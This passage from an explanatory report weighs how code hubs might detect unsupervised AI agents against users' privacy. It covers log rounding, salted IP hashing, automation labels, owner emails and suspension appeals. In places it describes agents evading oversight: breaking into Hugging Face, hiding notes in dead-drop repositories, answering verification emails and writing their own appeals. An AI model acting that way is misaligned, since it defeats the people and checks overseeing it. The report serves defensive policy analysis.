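The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers online services with users in the EU, even when the company is based elsewhere. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty on these services to monitor what their users store or to look for signs of illegal activity. An EU country therefore couldn't order GitHub to search all its repositories for wrongdoing by AI agents. Article 8 doesn't stop GitHub from searching on its own initiative, and under Article 7 a service doesn't lose its protection from liability just because it searches for illegal content in good faith.

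### What the hubs collect

GitHub's *General Privacy Statement* (2026), in effect since 27 April, lists IP addresses, device types and identifiers, session details and the date and time of requests among the data GitHub collects. GitHub uses this data for security, including automatic abuse detection, and infers users' general location from their IP addresses. It says it uses the minimum data each activity requires. It gives no fixed retention period, saying only that it keeps personal data while an account is active and for as long as it needs the data for purposes such as contracts, legal duties and disputes. Users therefore can't tell from the statement when GitHub deletes the record of a particular download.

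Hugging Face also automatically collects IP addresses and session locations, according to *Hugging Face Privacy Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy it quotes lets Hugging Face use this data for "security control", business operations, scientific research or any other interest "reasonably held as legitimate". That is broad enough to include a search for unsupervised agents, at least under the company's own terms. Hugging Face can also change the policy on ten days' notice, according to ConductAtlas.

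Hugging Face does state how long it keeps logs for one of its other services, which passes requests to AI models run by other companies. Its *Security & Compliance* says that it keeps debugging logs from that service for up to 30 days, and that these contain no user data or tokens.

### Why a hub might want closer logs

Hubs already hold much of this data, so a new search can start with existing records. Only a hub can see reads and certain links between accounts, such as twenty new accounts that all log in from the same IP address.

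Better logs could even protect innocent people. If a hub could see that a repository had many unrelated readers, it would have no reason to write to the owner. With only the upload schedule, it might flag thousands of people and ask each for an explanation.

A log may still exist after the reason for keeping it has gone. In March and April 2023, the US Justice Department sent three subpoenas to the foundation behind PyPI about five usernames. It wanted names, addresses, connection records and the IP addresses of everyone who had downloaded the five users' packages. The department gave no context, and the foundation's lawyers said it had to comply. According to *PyPI was subpoenaed* (PyPI, 2023), the foundation handed over email addresses, logins and the IP addresses used for uploads, in a log of project changes that went back to 2002.

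It couldn't hand over the downloaders' addresses because it hadn't kept them. Instead, it supplied records from a public dataset that has only a rough location for each download. A hub that kept every reader's address to find dead drops would have been able to hand them all over.

Companies can also use activity data without a subpoena. *Data Minimisation Potential for Timestamps in Git* (Burkert, Ansohn McDougall and Federrath, 2022) cites reports that the games company Xsolla used logs of employees' software activity to monitor their performance before mass layoffs. Stenzel (2026) estimates the working time behind each commit so that companies can divide costs between departments and document them for tax purposes. That aim is reasonable, but few programmers expect their commits to be used in tax records.

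Hubs can also expand the purposes for which they use data. GitHub's April 2026 statement allows it to share personal data with Microsoft, its parent company, for purposes that include training AI, which ConductAtlas records as a new provision. Break-ins can expose logged data as well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July read some of its search records.

A hub protects privacy more dependably by not holding agent-detection data than by promising to use it only for detecting agents. Such a promise would bind the hub's own staff, but it wouldn't stop a court from ordering the hub to hand over the data or a thief from stealing it.

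### Less exact times

A hub can hold less information by rounding the times it logs. The table compares quietfern's week with the dataset that receives a file every six hours.

| Precision of the log | Quietfern | Six-hourly dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Sleep, job, weekly rest and pace of work | Uploads almost exactly six hours apart |
| Hour | Sleep, job and weekly rest | Four uploads a day, six hours apart |
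| Day | Two or three pushes every day | Four uploads every day |
| Week | 17 pushes | 28 uploads |

Rounding times to the hour mostly protects people from a manager who wants to time their work. Burkert and colleagues tested rounding on 360 million commits by 160,000 fairly active GitHub users. With times rounded to five minutes, the median user had 75% as many distinct times as commits, and with times rounded to the hour, fewer than half as many. At that point, an observer could not measure the interval between many consecutive pieces of work. Hourly rounding would also make quietfern harder to trace through an internet provider. If one in five of the provider's million customers connects in a given hour, three pushes would leave 8,000 candidates instead of one. But hourly times would still show whether quietfern was active at night or on Saturdays.

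Daily counts protect privacy much better. Quietfern pushes on Friday morning and again on Saturday evening, so daily counts don't reveal the Sabbath-like gap between them, or Quietfern's sleep hours and time zone. The dataset's count is still four every day, which is decent evidence of a schedule.

The hub would lose some useful evidence. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity without a long break would appear only as four consecutive active days, which an enthusiastic human programmer could also produce. The logs would also no longer show that a client downloads each new file about 40 seconds after its upload.

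As a compromise, the hub could calculate a few figures from the exact times and then delete the times. For example, it might keep only the longest gap in each week, which would be 30.5 hours for quietfern's week and about six hours for the dataset. That figure would show that quietfern rests but not on which day, and a run of activity as long as MJ Rathbun's would still stand out.

Few people seem to need exact times for their work. Burkert and colleagues examined more than 20,000 Git settings files that users had published. Nearly 90% of the date formats that users had set in their shortcuts showed less than full precision, at least for older commits. Only 0.5% of their date filters needed minutes or seconds. These users were experienced enough to customise Git, so others may differ. Git has no setting for rounding times, but the researchers built a tool, git-privacy, that does it. Replacing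 exact timestamps in Taiga, a project-management program, took only limited changes to the code, according to *PrivacyDates* (2022).

If GitHub rounded only its internal logs, however, it would protect logins and downloads but not public pushes, whose exact times anyone can read.

### Scrambled addresses and shorter retention

A hub can also compare IP addresses without storing them. *Reducing Stored IP Data in PyPI* (PyPI, 2023) describes replacing the addresses with hashes. A hash is a string calculated from the address, and nobody can directly convert it back. The same address always gives the same hash, so staff can still see that two requests came from the same address. PyPI also removed IP addresses from one log after finding that it had only ever displayed them to administrators.

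Hashing alone is weak protection because IPv4, the older address format that much of the internet still uses, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. A computer that hashed 100 million a second could try them all in 43 seconds. PyPI therefore adds a secret value, called a salt, to each address before hashing and stores the salt outside the database, so a thief would need both the database and the salt. If a hub had kept its salt, an authority that already suspected one address could still ask the hub to hash it and look for a match.

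Hashing IP addresses with a salt works for finding dead drops as long as the salt stays the same. A hub that changed its salt every month and destroyed the old one could still notice that one client wrote and read a file in March, but it couldn't connect an upload in March with a download in September, so it would miss dormant dead drops. PyPI hadn't found a way to handle abuse without real IP addresses.

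A hub could also delete detailed logs after a short time, except for accounts that give a separate reason for concern, such as a complaint, a stolen token or a malware alert. In the last section's shortlist example, staff would look closely at only the 200 reported accounts. This would have been enough in the case of MJ Rathbun, but it would miss an agent that never contacts anybody, and it would come too late if the hub had already deleted the relevant logs.

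### Labels for declared automation

A hub could ask people to say which accounts they have automated. GitHub's terms already do part of this. They allow only humans to create accounts, but a person may set up a machine account, which can be used only for automated tasks. That person accepts the terms on the account's behalf, supplies a working email address and is responsible for what the machine does. Several people may direct the account, and each person may have one free machine account besides their own.

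The rule specifies who is responsible but doesn't mention a public label. Such a label would reveal only that a program does the uploading, so the hydrologist would lose little privacy. It would also reduce false alarms. If the owners of 80% of the 30,000 wrongly flagged repositories in the main example had declared their automation, and the hub ignored declared accounts, 6,000 false flags would remain. With the same 27 true flags, precision would rise from 0.09% to about 0.45%.

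That assumes no agent declares itself. An agent that knew the hub ignored labelled accounts would have a strong incentive to add the label. Labels would mainly help with agents that nobody is trying to hide, and they work best if the hub occasionally checks that the named owner still exists.

GitHub's rules wouldn't necessarily let it remove an undeclared agent either. An agent that registered its own account has broken them, but one using a forgetful researcher's machine account may not have, because the researcher is still responsible for what it does. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* also prohibit fake accounts and excessive automated bulk activity, but four uploads a day to one dataset would be unlikely to count as bulk activity.

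### Asking the owner to respond

The simplest check is to email the repository's owner and ask whether a person is in charge. This doesn't require profiling the owner's habits, and an honest answer would settle the question better than any log.

But an agent with access to the account's mailbox can also answer. The invented miraholt31 argued well enough to make a suspicious student doubt himself, and a polite message about a river gauge would be much easier to write than those arguments.

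Suppose that a hub emails the owners of 1,000 suspicious repositories, ten of which belong to unsupervised agents, and that 70% of the 990 innocent owners reply. The other 297 are on holiday, have changed their address or think the message is a scam. If none of the agents can read email, the 307 silent accounts include all ten, so about 3% of them are agents. If eight of the ten agents reply, only two of the 299 silent accounts are agents, or 0.7%. That is less than the 1% the hub started with, so the hub would be wrong to treat silence as a sign of an agent.

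A stricter identity check, such as a video call or a passport, would stop more agents. It would also end pseudonymity for everyone the hub questioned, and a person in a repressive state might rather lose the account than identify themselves. Passing the check also wouldn't prove that a person supervises the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator could have joined a video call, but said they didn't check the agent's hostile post.

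A hub could instead make upload permission expire once a year unless someone renews it by touching a physical security key. The hydrologist could do this on the spring visit to the gauge. The hub would learn only that a person was there that day, and because the rule would apply to every account, it wouldn't need to guess which ones were suspicious. An owner could still touch the key without checking what the agent had done. Some useful scripts would also stop because their owners had forgotten them, although that might be a good time to decide whether to keep running them.

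### Suspension and appeal

If a hub suspends the river gauge's account by mistake, the gauge can't upload its readings. If it can store only a day's data, any readings taken after that day and before someone fixes the problem would be lost permanently. Other owners could lose access to a training run's only checkpoint, or to a package that thousands of programs download.

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a service that suspends a user for breaking the law or its terms generally has to explain why. The explanation must cover the facts the service relied on, any use of automated tools, the rule it applied and how to challenge the decision. Articles 20 and 21 add a free complaints process, open for at least six months, and access to an independent dispute body. Staff must supervise complaint decisions, which can't be wholly automated. Both of these articles apply to platforms that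 publish users' material, with exemptions for small companies.

These duties take time. If a tenth of the 30,027 flagged owners in the main example lost their accounts and appealed, and each appeal took half an hour, the hub would need about 1,500 staff hours. An agent can also write its own appeal, probably in better English than many of the innocent owners. If the hub explained its decision honestly, the agent's operator would learn which signal to avoid next time.

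A hub could reduce the harm from wrongly flagging a repository by pausing new uploads first and leaving the existing files readable. An innocent owner would then lose some days of updates instead of years of work. But if the repository was a dead drop, the agent's next session could still download its notes and continue from another account.
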